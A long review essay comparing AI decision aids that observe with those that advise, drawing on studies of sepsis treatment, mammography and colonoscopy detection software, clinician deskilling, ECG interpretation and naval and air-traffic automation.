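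Overall, the hints helped pilots think beyond what the software covered, and pilots accepted them more readily than recommendations. Pilots decided faster when they got hints first and recommendations later. This supports showing people information about the situation early, while they have time to think about it, and still giving them a recommendation later.

The hints were partly interpretations. The same 16-knot crosswind might appear unmarked in normal flight but turn yellow or red after an engine failure.

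### Eight kinds of cue

A decision-support screen usually combines several kinds of information, so it is hard to tell which kind influenced a decision. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) separates this information into eight cues for doctors treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Two cues describe the patient by listing features that are typical or unusual compared with similar patients. Two give predictions, one a risk score and the other whether the risk differs with the treatment. Two report how often other doctors gave a treatment to similar patients and whether most of them agreed. Of the last two, one mentions a treatment and the other recommends one outright.

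The researchers first followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four difficult patients. The physicians saw some combination of cues for three of the patients and none for the other. The researchers identified eleven ways the cues influenced reasoning, from confirming a plan to making a doctor doubt it.

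The list of unusual features is the cue most like an observation. For one patient in the study, Deborah, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, which would normally be a reason to hold back on fluids. Her notes also said that a recent heart scan had found no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time on the contradiction, concluded that the old problem had resolved, and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six who treated her without AI gave more than a litre. So flagging a reason for caution made physicians more willing to give fluid. The study didn't score the treatments, so we don't know whether the extra fluid was good for her. The list of typical features had no visible influence on anyone.

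Software that lists possible treatments without evaluating or recommending them can still influence doctors' decisions. For a patient called Richard, every version of the software mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 physicians who saw the software's output, twelve considered diuretics and nine of them prescribed the drugs. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them.

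Several doctors liked the idea of software that would interrupt their habits when a patient did not improve, but some wanted to see it only after forming their own impression of the patient.

### The sepsis experiment

Some of the same researchers then ran a much larger experiment between October and December 2025, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). It is the most direct test so far of whether less prescriptive advice helps experts.

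Their software finds the 100 past patients most like the current one and sorts them by which of twelve treatment plans they received. The plans combine four choices about fluids with three about vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline. The software recommends the plan with the lowest death rate among these patients. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had given. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. Doctors need the most help with these cases, so the researchers chose six of them for the experiment.

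The 228 participants were critical-care physicians in the United States. Each chose treatments for four to six of the patients, using written histories and readings. For all but one of the patients, they also saw the software's advice in one of three forms, which the researchers assigned at random: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five experts had rated every possible treatment for each patient without seeing the software's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if it had their highest rating.

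| Advice | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | |

Physicians did best with the single recommendation, although following it every time would have been far worse than using no software. Only its advantage over the options to avoid was statistically significant. Its lead of about nine points over unaided physicians was not quite significant (p = 0.077), nor was its lead over the options to consider (p = 0.14). Neither list of options differed significantly from no advice. In the preregistered analysis, which used the experts' full seven-point ratings, the advantage over the options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049). A supplementary analysis that accounted for the quality of the advice and accepted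 treatments that were merely good enough found the single recommendation significantly better than no advice.

Physicians who received poor recommendations seem to have done well by changing them. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other, and called a plan adjacent if it was one step away from the recommended one. For example, if the software recommended stopping both, a physician might choose the adjacent plan of stopping the fluids but keeping one vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, 39 per cent of physicians who saw it chose an adjacent plan, compared with 26 per cent of those without advice. When it was good, 21 per cent did, compared with 49 per cent. The first difference was not significant by itself, but the contrast between the two differences was. With poor recommendations, adjacent plans were also optimal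 far more often than plans further away.

Participants didn't always catch bad advice. Seeing a recommendation raised the share who chose exactly that plan from 8 to 27 per cent, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The researchers added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data, to explain the main result. With only six patients, good treatments may have been so close to bad recommendations partly by luck.

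The physicians' comments suggest why a single clear recommendation might help. Seven wrote that the software made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of these had received the single recommendation. One felt that somebody was watching and judging the decision. Physicians given options to consider complained that opposing suggestions seemed equally confident, and 23 of those given options to avoid would rather have known what to do. A physician given one recommendation has a definite idea to test, as Rudolph's best trainees did, although the idea comes from the machine.

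This result counts against the assumption that advice becomes safer as it becomes less prescriptive. It doesn't count in the same way against machines that observe, because every form of advice tested named treatments, even if only as options to avoid. No one was shown a screen that highlighted important readings and left the choice of treatment to the physician.

The unaided decisions come closest to such a test. Researchers selected and laid out each patient's current blood pressure, often the pressure some hours earlier, the laboratory results and the urine output for physicians to read. The physicians had good observations but no advice, and their lower score suggests that good observations may not be enough in hard cases. On a real ward, though, somebody first has to notice that the pressure is falling, and an observing machine would help with that. A few physicians asked for something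 like this. Three wanted the AI only to show evidence, and eight wanted it to describe or summarise the patient.

### Trials without a recommendation

Other recent studies withhold the recommendation but don't compare the result with giving one. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for security analysts, who decide whether a network alert is a real attack and of what kind. An alert can come with dozens of measurements. The assistant learns from past investigations which groups of measurements are useful for which alerts, and shows only those. The investigations came from simulated analysts because records of real investigations are scarce.

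Thirteen people, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system, then classified alerts with and without the assistant. In both conditions, they saw evidence for and against each type of attack but no recommended answer. With all the measurements on the screen, they gave 34 correct answers out of 52 (65 per cent) and took about 187 seconds for each alert. With the assistant's selection of measurements, they gave 45 correct answers (87 per cent) and took 142 seconds. Seven of the eleven additional correct answers were for false alarms, which nobody had recognised with the full set. The software by itself classified 75 per cent of the alerts correctly.

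When participants could switch between the selection and the full set, their accuracy fell back to 65 per cent. This condition always came last, so the participants may have been tired. Still, the experiment suggests that choosing which observations to show can matter a great deal even when the system makes no recommendation. An expert might gain less from the selection, or need a measurement that it left out.

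In Quan and Chin (2026), *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, the assistant adds even less information of its own. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, took notes, and decided when to stop and choose. The assistant, a language model, only restated their notes, either as a short gist or in more detail, and asked what they still needed to know. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants made more accurate and confident decisions with the assistant than without it, especially when the useful facts arrived in no predictable pattern. The benefit may have come partly from the prompt to stop and think, which doesn't require a machine to observe anything.

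People seem willing to look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, 64 per cent of participants opened both source documents for every claim they assessed, and only three of 208 never opened any. They found the documents useful more often than anything else on the screen, including the AI's explanations. But they also saw the AI's prediction, so the study can't show how well they would have judged the claims from the documents alone.

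A direct comparison would not be hard to arrange. Researchers could give the same sepsis cases to three groups of physicians. The first group would also see a recommended treatment, the second would see only a list of each patient's unusual features, and the third would have no software. The list already exists as one of the eight cues. The trial should include simple cases as well as complex ones, because a recommendation that is usually right may save time on the simple ones. It should also include long records in which a physician could overlook important readings.

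## Detection tools in medical imaging

Medical imaging offers evidence of what happens when doctors use a detector every day for years, which experiments with a few dozen people can't show. Since 1998, American radiologists have had software that marks suspicious spots, and researchers have compared results for hundreds of thousands of patients.

The field distinguishes between computer-aided detection and computer-aided diagnosis. Detection software marks a spot on an image, for example with a circle on a breast X-ray or a box round a growth in the bowel, and leaves the doctor to decide what it is. Diagnosis software also labels the spot, for instance as probably cancerous or probably harmless. Detection software therefore comes close to only observing, while diagnosis software also interprets.

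How close a detection tool's mark is to a plain observation depends on the organ. If the tool draws a box around a growth on a video of the bowel, a doctor can check it at once and often remove the growth during the same examination. A circle on a breast X-ray may surround a pale patch that anyone can see, but pale patches are common, and finding out whether this one is cancer takes further imaging or a tissue sample. Singling out that patch already involves some interpretation.

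### Marks on mammograms

The FDA approved detection software for mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, in 1998. Radiologists were meant to read the image first, then turn on the software's marks and check whether they had missed anything. In early laboratory tests, the software marked a high share of the cancers on selected images. Its use grew quickly after 2002, when Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, increased what it paid for the software. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74 per cent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

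Results in ordinary practice were disappointing. At seven American centres that adopted detection software between 1998 and 2002, biopsies rose by about a fifth, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms, while cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. The radiologists were new to the software, though, and digital mammography was only beginning to replace film.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with software that marks suspicious areas. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with it and 87.3 per cent without, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was also nearly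 the same. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

A more worrying result came from 107 radiologists in the same study who had read some mammograms with the marks and some without. They caught 83.3 per cent of cancers with the marks and 89.6 per cent without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup, and the radiologists may have seen different patients at the centres that lacked the software. But it fits an earlier experiment by Taplin, in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible growth abnormal if the software had not marked it. Although the software misses some cancers, the absence of a mark seems to have reassured the radiologists, which is the form of automation bias that can occur without the machine giving any advice.

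Low base rates also made the marks hard to use. On the most optimistic estimate that Lehman and colleagues consider, the software would reveal one additional cancer per 1,000 women, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have to dismiss 10,000 to 20,000 false marks to find five more cancers, and after the first few hundred she might understandably dismiss a true one.

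### The Swedish trial

Newer software, trained by machine learning, is more accurate. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a test in which one such system raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83 to 86 per cent and their specificity from 77 to 79 per cent without slowing them down. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either screening with AI or the usual practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

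*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier results and the workload.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
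|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost no additional false alarms. The reduction in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show only that AI would not raise this rate much, and it succeeded.

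The higher sensitivity may partly reflect cancers that would never have harmed the woman, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and it rises whenever screening finds more. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer between screenings. Many of the rest of the 76 would probably have been found in a later round. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that many women benefited from earlier treatment, but some may have been treated unnecessarily.

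The software in the trial did more than observe. It interpreted images, allocated the radiologists' attention and, for a few women, recommended an action. It gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read the image. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. Radiologists could see the score from the start. In the highest-scoring group, about 1 per cent of women, they were instructed to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

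It also marked suspicious spots, but only on images that scored 8 or more. Its makers had calibrated the scores to put roughly a tenth of mammograms at each level, so for around 70 per cent of women the radiologist received the machine's interpretation as a score, with no marks to show the observations behind it.

Hernström and colleagues say they showed the scores to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is rare among similar images, and miss fewer cancers when they know it is common. In terms of Bayes' rule, the machine supplied a base rate for each woman and the radiologist added a reading of the image. This nearly reverses the formal division of the work and risks counting some evidence twice, because the score and the radiologist's reading come from the same image.

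The radiologists still did a good deal of judging. They called back only 38.9 per cent of the women in the highest-scoring group, despite the instruction. Of the 1,110 women they called back, 169 had reported symptoms, which the software's input does not include.

It is hard to tell which part of the arrangement produced the benefit. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, added AI to human reading in other ways and found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers, compared with 29 per cent in the later Swedish trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the software or from how the trial fitted it into the radiologists' work. A third group of radiologists who saw the software's marks but not its scores would have helped to separate the two.

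Studies without random assignment also found higher detection rates with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the detection rate in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false alarms fell by about a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 5.7 per 1,000 without AI and 6.7 with it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, says the Swedish results confirm that AI-supported reading has a place in the future of breast screening.

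### Boxes in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software draws a box on the live video wherever it detects a possible growth.

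*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 early randomised trials, which found that the software raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In an Italian trial, the rate rose from 40 to 54 per cent, mainly because doctors found more growths smaller than 9 millimetres. Small growths seldom become dangerous, so a large rise in the detection rate may prevent much less cancer than it appears to.

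Later results were weaker. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial from 2024, found no significant improvement in adenoma detection. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 44 per cent of examinations with the software and 43 per cent without. With the software, they found more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook and can also become cancerous.

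In a Norwegian trial of AI software for colonoscopy, seven less experienced doctors found growths they judged to be at least 5 millimetres across in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had the software and 39.5 per cent while they used it (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Six experienced doctors did not improve. The less experienced doctors probably did benefit, but how much is uncertain, because beginners may overestimate how large a growth is.

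It is still unknown whether any of this reduces cancer. According to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a 2026 comment, the answer is expected to come from large studies such as ACCEPT, a trial of detection software in several countries' screening programmes.

More boxes also mean more decisions for the doctor, who has to choose whether to remove each small growth and send it to a laboratory. Computer-aided diagnosis could help by labelling a growth as an adenoma or as harmless, so that she could leave the harmless ones in place. The label would be an interpretation, since confirming it normally requires a pathologist to examine the tissue. If the software draws a box round a fold in the bowel, the doctor can see that it is a fold, but if it labels an adenoma harmless and she believes it, the adenoma stays in the patient. The doctors in the Norwegian trial had no diagnosis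 software, so the trial's results reflect the boxes alone.

### Doctors without the boxes

Four Polish centres in the ACCEPT trial introduced detection software at the end of 2021. From then on, the software was on or off depending on the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues could therefore examine how well doctors did without the software once they were used to having it on other days.

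Researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before detection software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 previous colonoscopies, performed both sets. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This drop of 6 percentage points was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, although the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

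The software took over part of the search for growths but did not diagnose anything or recommend treatment. The doctors' own ability to spot growths seems to have got worse. Limiting the machine to observation preserves doctors' practice in interpreting, but gives them less practice in observing. They still need that skill to find the growths that the software misses.

Eye-tracking research offers a possible mechanism. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Troya in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. The doctors may have been waiting for boxes to appear. If that habit carried over to days without the software, they would miss growths even though they could still recognise one.

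The software may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists other possible explanations: general trends over time, changes in the patients and the season. The study's researchers did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had been referred, so they could only partly adjust for such changes.

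Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Workload is another possible cause. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI but excluding the first 100 at each centre. Doctors doing nearly twice as many examinations may have hurried.

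The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was greater in centres that started with higher detection rates, and took this to mean that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But chance alone would produce a similar pattern, because a centre that happens to have an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three, regardless of its equipment.

The harm to patients is uncertain too. Doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. The growths they missed may have been mostly small, but advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a substantial change in their detection.

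Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who can rely on the boxes may spend less effort scanning each frame and more exposing hidden parts of the lining or deciding which growths matter. That exchange would be reasonable while the software is on. But in the Polish study it was off, and the doctors knew that, so they had good reason to resume scanning for themselves.

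### The Norwegian follow-up

The Norwegian trial is the most direct follow-up so far. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, each working first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The Polish figure for examinations with AI comes from Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025).

| Doctors and what they found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, once they had used it |
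|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors: any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors: growths of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors: growths of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Among the experienced doctors, three found fewer growths than at the start and three found more, about as expected by chance.

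The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had picked up a bad habit rather than lost an ability, and "deskilling" would be too strong a word. The effect would still matter to a hospital that uses the software every day, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the system failed.

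The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. It left out growths under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were overlooking. Its experienced doctors gained nothing from the software and may never have relied on it much. Its estimate for them is also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The passage of time complicates the comparison for the less experienced doctors. Their examinations without the software at the end came on average 17 months after those at the start, and doctors who are still learning might be expected to improve in that time. After adjustment for differences between patients, they had hardly improved. They may have already reached their usual level, or the software may have slowed their learning. There was no comparison group that trained without the software, so we can't tell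 whether either explanation is right. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

A Japanese group led by Okumura followed doctors for three years and found that their unaided detection rates did not fall after the detection software was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because three years of ordinary experience could hide a loss of skill.

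### Consequences for trials and for practice

If the Polish effect is real, it also changes how to read the trials that favour AI. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with it and 22.4 per cent without it. In a trial that began at that point, the software would appear to improve detection by about 3 percentage points. But the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they had any software. The differences between 25.3 per cent and each of the other two rates are not statistically significant, so either could be due to chance. Still, Budzyń's team warned in its reply to the letters that a loss of skill in the comparison groups of randomised trials might exaggerate the benefit of AI.

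In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the same 16 radiologists read mammograms for both the AI-supported group and the usual-practice group, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. If working with AI made them less careful without it, usual practice would have looked worse than it was. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the reduced workload would be a large benefit even if it did. A trial could avoid the problem by assigning each hospital to a single method.

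Hospitals can try to preserve doctors' skill at searching images by choosing when the software's marks appear. In the Swedish trial, radiologists read each image without marks and turned them on only at the end, so they kept practising the search. This is harder in a colonoscopy, where the box appears on the live video while the doctor is still looking.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the software off. In a letter printed alongside theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov ask for the same in training programmes, because trainees who learn with the software on may never develop the search patterns of the best doctors. They add that professional societies are writing guidance based on scarce evidence. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has since published a curriculum for the safe use of AI.

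But switching the software off now and then may not be enough. After it arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. Practice sessions might work better if doctors learned afterwards which growths they had missed, for example by running the software on a recording of the examination. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track detection rates with and without AI separately. A hospital that recorded only the combined rate could see it rise while its doctors became worse at finding what the software misses.

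## Whether people accept an observing machine more readily than an advising one

Supporters of the observing machine claim that professionals will use it more willingly than a machine that gives advice, because professionals are held responsible for what happens. If the patient whose blood pressure fell during the night dies, the family and the hospital will question the doctor, whatever the monitor recommended. If she could only accept or reject its recommendation, she has to answer for a decision she had little part in making. A monitor that reports the fall in pressure leaves her usual role intact, so they argue that she has less reason to resent it. The quick spread of detection software among American radiologists doesn't show that they wanted it, because Medicare paid extra for its use.

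### The double bind

Woods made this argument in 1985 about expert systems, programs meant to match a specialist's decisions. In the design he criticises, the doctor starts a session and the program decides what to ask. She types in the answers, receives a solution, perhaps asks for an explanation, and then accepts or overrides the result. The engineers concentrate on making the program usually right, and leave her to examine the patient and give drugs because the program can't. She ends up as the link between the program and the patient, gathering the data it needs and filtering out its bad answers.

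A clinician can in principle override a program's advice, but Woods doubts that she can in practice. If she overrides a program that is usually right and the patient dies, the consequences for her may be so serious that she stops overriding it, whatever the circumstances. Or she may find reasons to call the program unreliable and reject everything it produces. Woods calls this a double bind of responsibility and authority, and notes that researchers had already seen it with simpler decision aids that gave solutions. Referring a patient to a human specialist seldom causes this problem, because the specialist usually takes over both the authority and the responsibility.

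Filtering is also hard work. Woods quotes a complaint about software for laying out computer chips. The program leaves five wires unconnected, and the engineer has to finish the job. He doesn't know why the program put the parts where it did, so he has to think through the whole layout. An experienced engineer might reasonably prefer to do the job himself from the start.

Developers at the time tended to treat acceptance as a separate problem from the quality of the advice. They proposed winning doctors over with conveniences such as electronic forms. Two even suggested letting doctors enter facts that the doctors considered important but the program didn't use. Woods thought users' reluctance was very often a symptom of a bad division of work.

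He wanted the machine to act more like a member of the doctor's staff, supplying evidence while the doctor stayed in charge of the problem. He drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of people seeking help from a university's computer advisers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a problem that only resembled the real one. In the better sessions, the two worked out together what the problem was.

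However, Woods's alternative would have to interpret the case, as well as observe it, to warn a doctor that her plan lacked a prerequisite or to report a likely side effect. His analysis is a good argument against giving her a finished solution, but a weaker one for withholding every interpretation. It also concerns a hypothetical system, and he gives no figures for how often the double bind occurs.

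A machine that only marks things can also leave people having to justify disagreeing with it. If a radiologist dismisses a circle on a mammogram, the spot turns out to be cancer, and the hospital has kept the marked image, she will have to explain why she ignored the mark, much as if she had overridden a diagnosis. To avoid that, she may call back women she would otherwise have cleared. A measurement such as a blood pressure reading is easier to set aside, because it doesn't imply that she should do anything.

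### What hospitals adopted

The history of medical computing seems to support the claim that people accept observing machines more readily than advising ones. Computers became routine in imaging departments and laboratories, while programs that gave diagnostic advice had much more trouble finding users. *Decision Support in Medicine* (Wendt, Knaup-Gregori and Winter, 2000) reported that clinical decision support was still not in widespread use after several decades of research. A later review, *Factors Known to Influence Acceptance of Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Kilsdonk, Peute and colleagues), put the failure rate at over 50 per cent, even though such systems had been shown to improve care.

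The best-known adviser was MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend treatment for serious infections. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by its developers, describes three tests. In the first, five Stanford specialists reviewed its advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood and approved of just under 75 per cent of it. They complained that they couldn't get a feel for the patients from a printout of questions and answers, and wondered how the program could. They also seemed to hold it to different, perhaps stricter, standards than a human consultant. In the second test, ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, again approved of about 75 per cent.

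For the third test, on meningitis, the developers hid which advice came from the program. MYCIN now did about as well as specialists in infectious disease. Its score of 75 per cent, which had seemed mediocre, turned out to be better than Stanford's faculty generally achieved under the same criteria. The score had partly reflected how much experts disagree with one another.

MYCIN never entered routine use, but this doesn't show that doctors rejected it for giving advice. According to its developers, hardly anyone had formally tested whether intended users would accept expert systems. Many of those users were not used to typing, and the developers recognised that a program could fail because it took too much of a doctor's time, even if its advice was good.

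Scanners and laboratory machines also gave doctors information they could not get with their own eyes and hands, an advantage unrelated to whether a machine observes or advises. MYCIN, whereas, offered a judgment that a doctor could make herself or get from a colleague. Software that draws boxes around growths is more like MYCIN in this respect, since a doctor can look for growths without it. The success of scanners is therefore weak evidence that doctors will welcome this software.

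Some successful systems have gone well beyond observing. Greenes (2014), in *Features of Computer-Based Clinical Decision Support*, finds that most of the success has come from simple checks, such as whether a prescribed dose is within the recommended range or conflicts with an allergy. Prescribing software can even block a dangerous order, which is more forceful than any recommendation. A pacemaker determines when to stimulate the heart and does so without anyone's approval. Greenes attributes the success of the simple checks mainly to decisions that are easier to model and data that are easier to capture. Diagnosis often depends on details the computer does not have.

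He also takes professional pride seriously. Doctors have long complained that computers and automated guidelines lead to "cookbook medicine", and he says guidelines are a main target of their worries about autonomy. HealthExec's *Patients view docs using CDS tools as less capable* reports on University of Missouri research in which patients thought less of physicians who used decision-support software than of those who judged unaided or asked a colleague. A doctor might therefore avoid an advising machine she privately finds useful.

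### One machine that measures and diagnoses

ECG machines allow a closer comparison between observing and advising, because many of them print measurements and a diagnosis on the same sheet. They are also an exception to the history of failed advisory systems. Computers have helped to interpret ECGs since the 1950s, and *Evolution and Evaluation of ECG Interpretation Systems* (van Bemmel, Kors and colleagues, 1990) already used the programs to illustrate how to validate decision support.

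Doctors don't necessarily rely on the diagnosis printed on the sheet. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians, most of whom distrusted the software they had. One said that ignoring the automatic reading was probably the first thing doctors were taught about interpreting a trace. A junior doctor recalled being terrified when a sheet had "STEMI", a type of heart attack, printed at the top but the doctor could see no sign of one.

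The junior doctor could have checked a measurement against the trace, but ruling out a heart attack was much harder. This small example of the double bind shows why a junior doctor in particular might prefer an observation to advice.

The clearest evidence that doctors distinguish between observing and advising machines comes from a Stockholm interview study, *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026). The 12 physicians interviewed read heart traces daily or almost daily and used the same software. Several considered it reliable for measuring intervals and recognising normal traces. They were more sceptical about its other findings, and one pointed out that a trace can resemble one disease when the rest of the case suggests another.

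But "normal" is also an interpretation, because it implies that the trace shows no sign of any disease the software can recognise. The physicians seem to have trusted it because it was usually right. Another physician was irritated by an observation, "nonspecific ST-T changes", which describes the shape of the trace without naming a disease. The physician had already checked the changes and dismissed them.

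The British researchers asked clinicians more directly whether future AI should highlight abnormalities or name conditions, and the answers were divided. An emergency doctor objected to diagnoses because the software would have only the trace and not the rest of the patient's story. Others thought a reliable diagnosis, shown with the part of the trace it came from, could help people learn. An anaesthetist worried that highlighting one area would draw attention away from the others, which is an objection to observing machines too. Most did not much mind whether they could understand how the software reached its answer, as long as it was accurate.

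Some doctors would rather have less to interpret. One emergency doctor, who signs off other people's heart traces, wanted "to know less" because the department was already overwhelmed. In the sepsis experiment, some physicians who saw only treatments to avoid complained that they wanted to know what to do. An observing machine saves such doctors some searching, but they still have to work out what the findings mean and what to do about them, and they may not have time for that.

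Both sets of interviews are small, and most of the questions about AI concerned software the doctors had not yet used, so what they say they would accept may differ from what they would use in practice. They might also welcome software that doesn't help them. *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, an older review, found that practising clinicians regarded immediate computer readings as a significant improvement, although the readings had not made human interpretation much more accurate.

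### Naval officers and air traffic controllers

The doctor's problem is even worse for officers on a warship, who may have a minute or two to decide whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. In *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, Rummel (1995) showed 16 American naval officers a set of possible displays. Some plotted an aircraft's height or speed over time, while others suggested what its pilot intended and listed the evidence. The officers, who had served for 18 years on average, rated the displays and explained how they would use them in a simulated encounter.

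*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, reports that officers in similar evaluations wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to engage a target. The designers therefore let officers call up the data for any aircraft or ship. This supports the idea that people responsible for a grave decision want to see the evidence for it.

The officers had asked for a way to check the machine's conclusions, but they seem to have been happy to receive the conclusions as well. The prototype also classified each contact as a threat or not, and listed the evidence for and against this assessment, along with the assumptions an officer would have to make to believe it. Another display showed which actions the officers still had to take, such as issuing a warning, and the earliest and latest moment for each. The designers had a good reason to include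 this display. Most of the recorded errors in earlier simulations were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures, and raw data would not have helped anybody remember them. Experienced officers made significantly better decisions with the prototype and gave it very positive reviews.

Bekier, in *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, found that air traffic controllers were willing to accept automation only up to the point where it took decisions away from them. People who were not controllers had the same tipping point, so professional pride can't be the whole explanation. Controllers' trust in automation and job satisfaction explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in their willingness to accept automation. But a controller who may decline a recommendation still makes the decision, so the tipping point is evidence of resistance to machines that act by themselves,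 and weaker evidence about whether people prefer machines that observe to machines that recommend.

In interviews reported in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology* (Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson, 2011), 20 controllers wanted machines to take over boring, standard tasks and leave them the work on the radar screen. They particularly valued detecting when two aircraft were on course to come too close and deciding what to do about it. An observing machine would take over the detecting. People can be as attached to observing as to judging, and a radiologist who enjoys searching an image may feel the same way. The controllers' most common complaint about their existing tools was that the tools were awkward to use.

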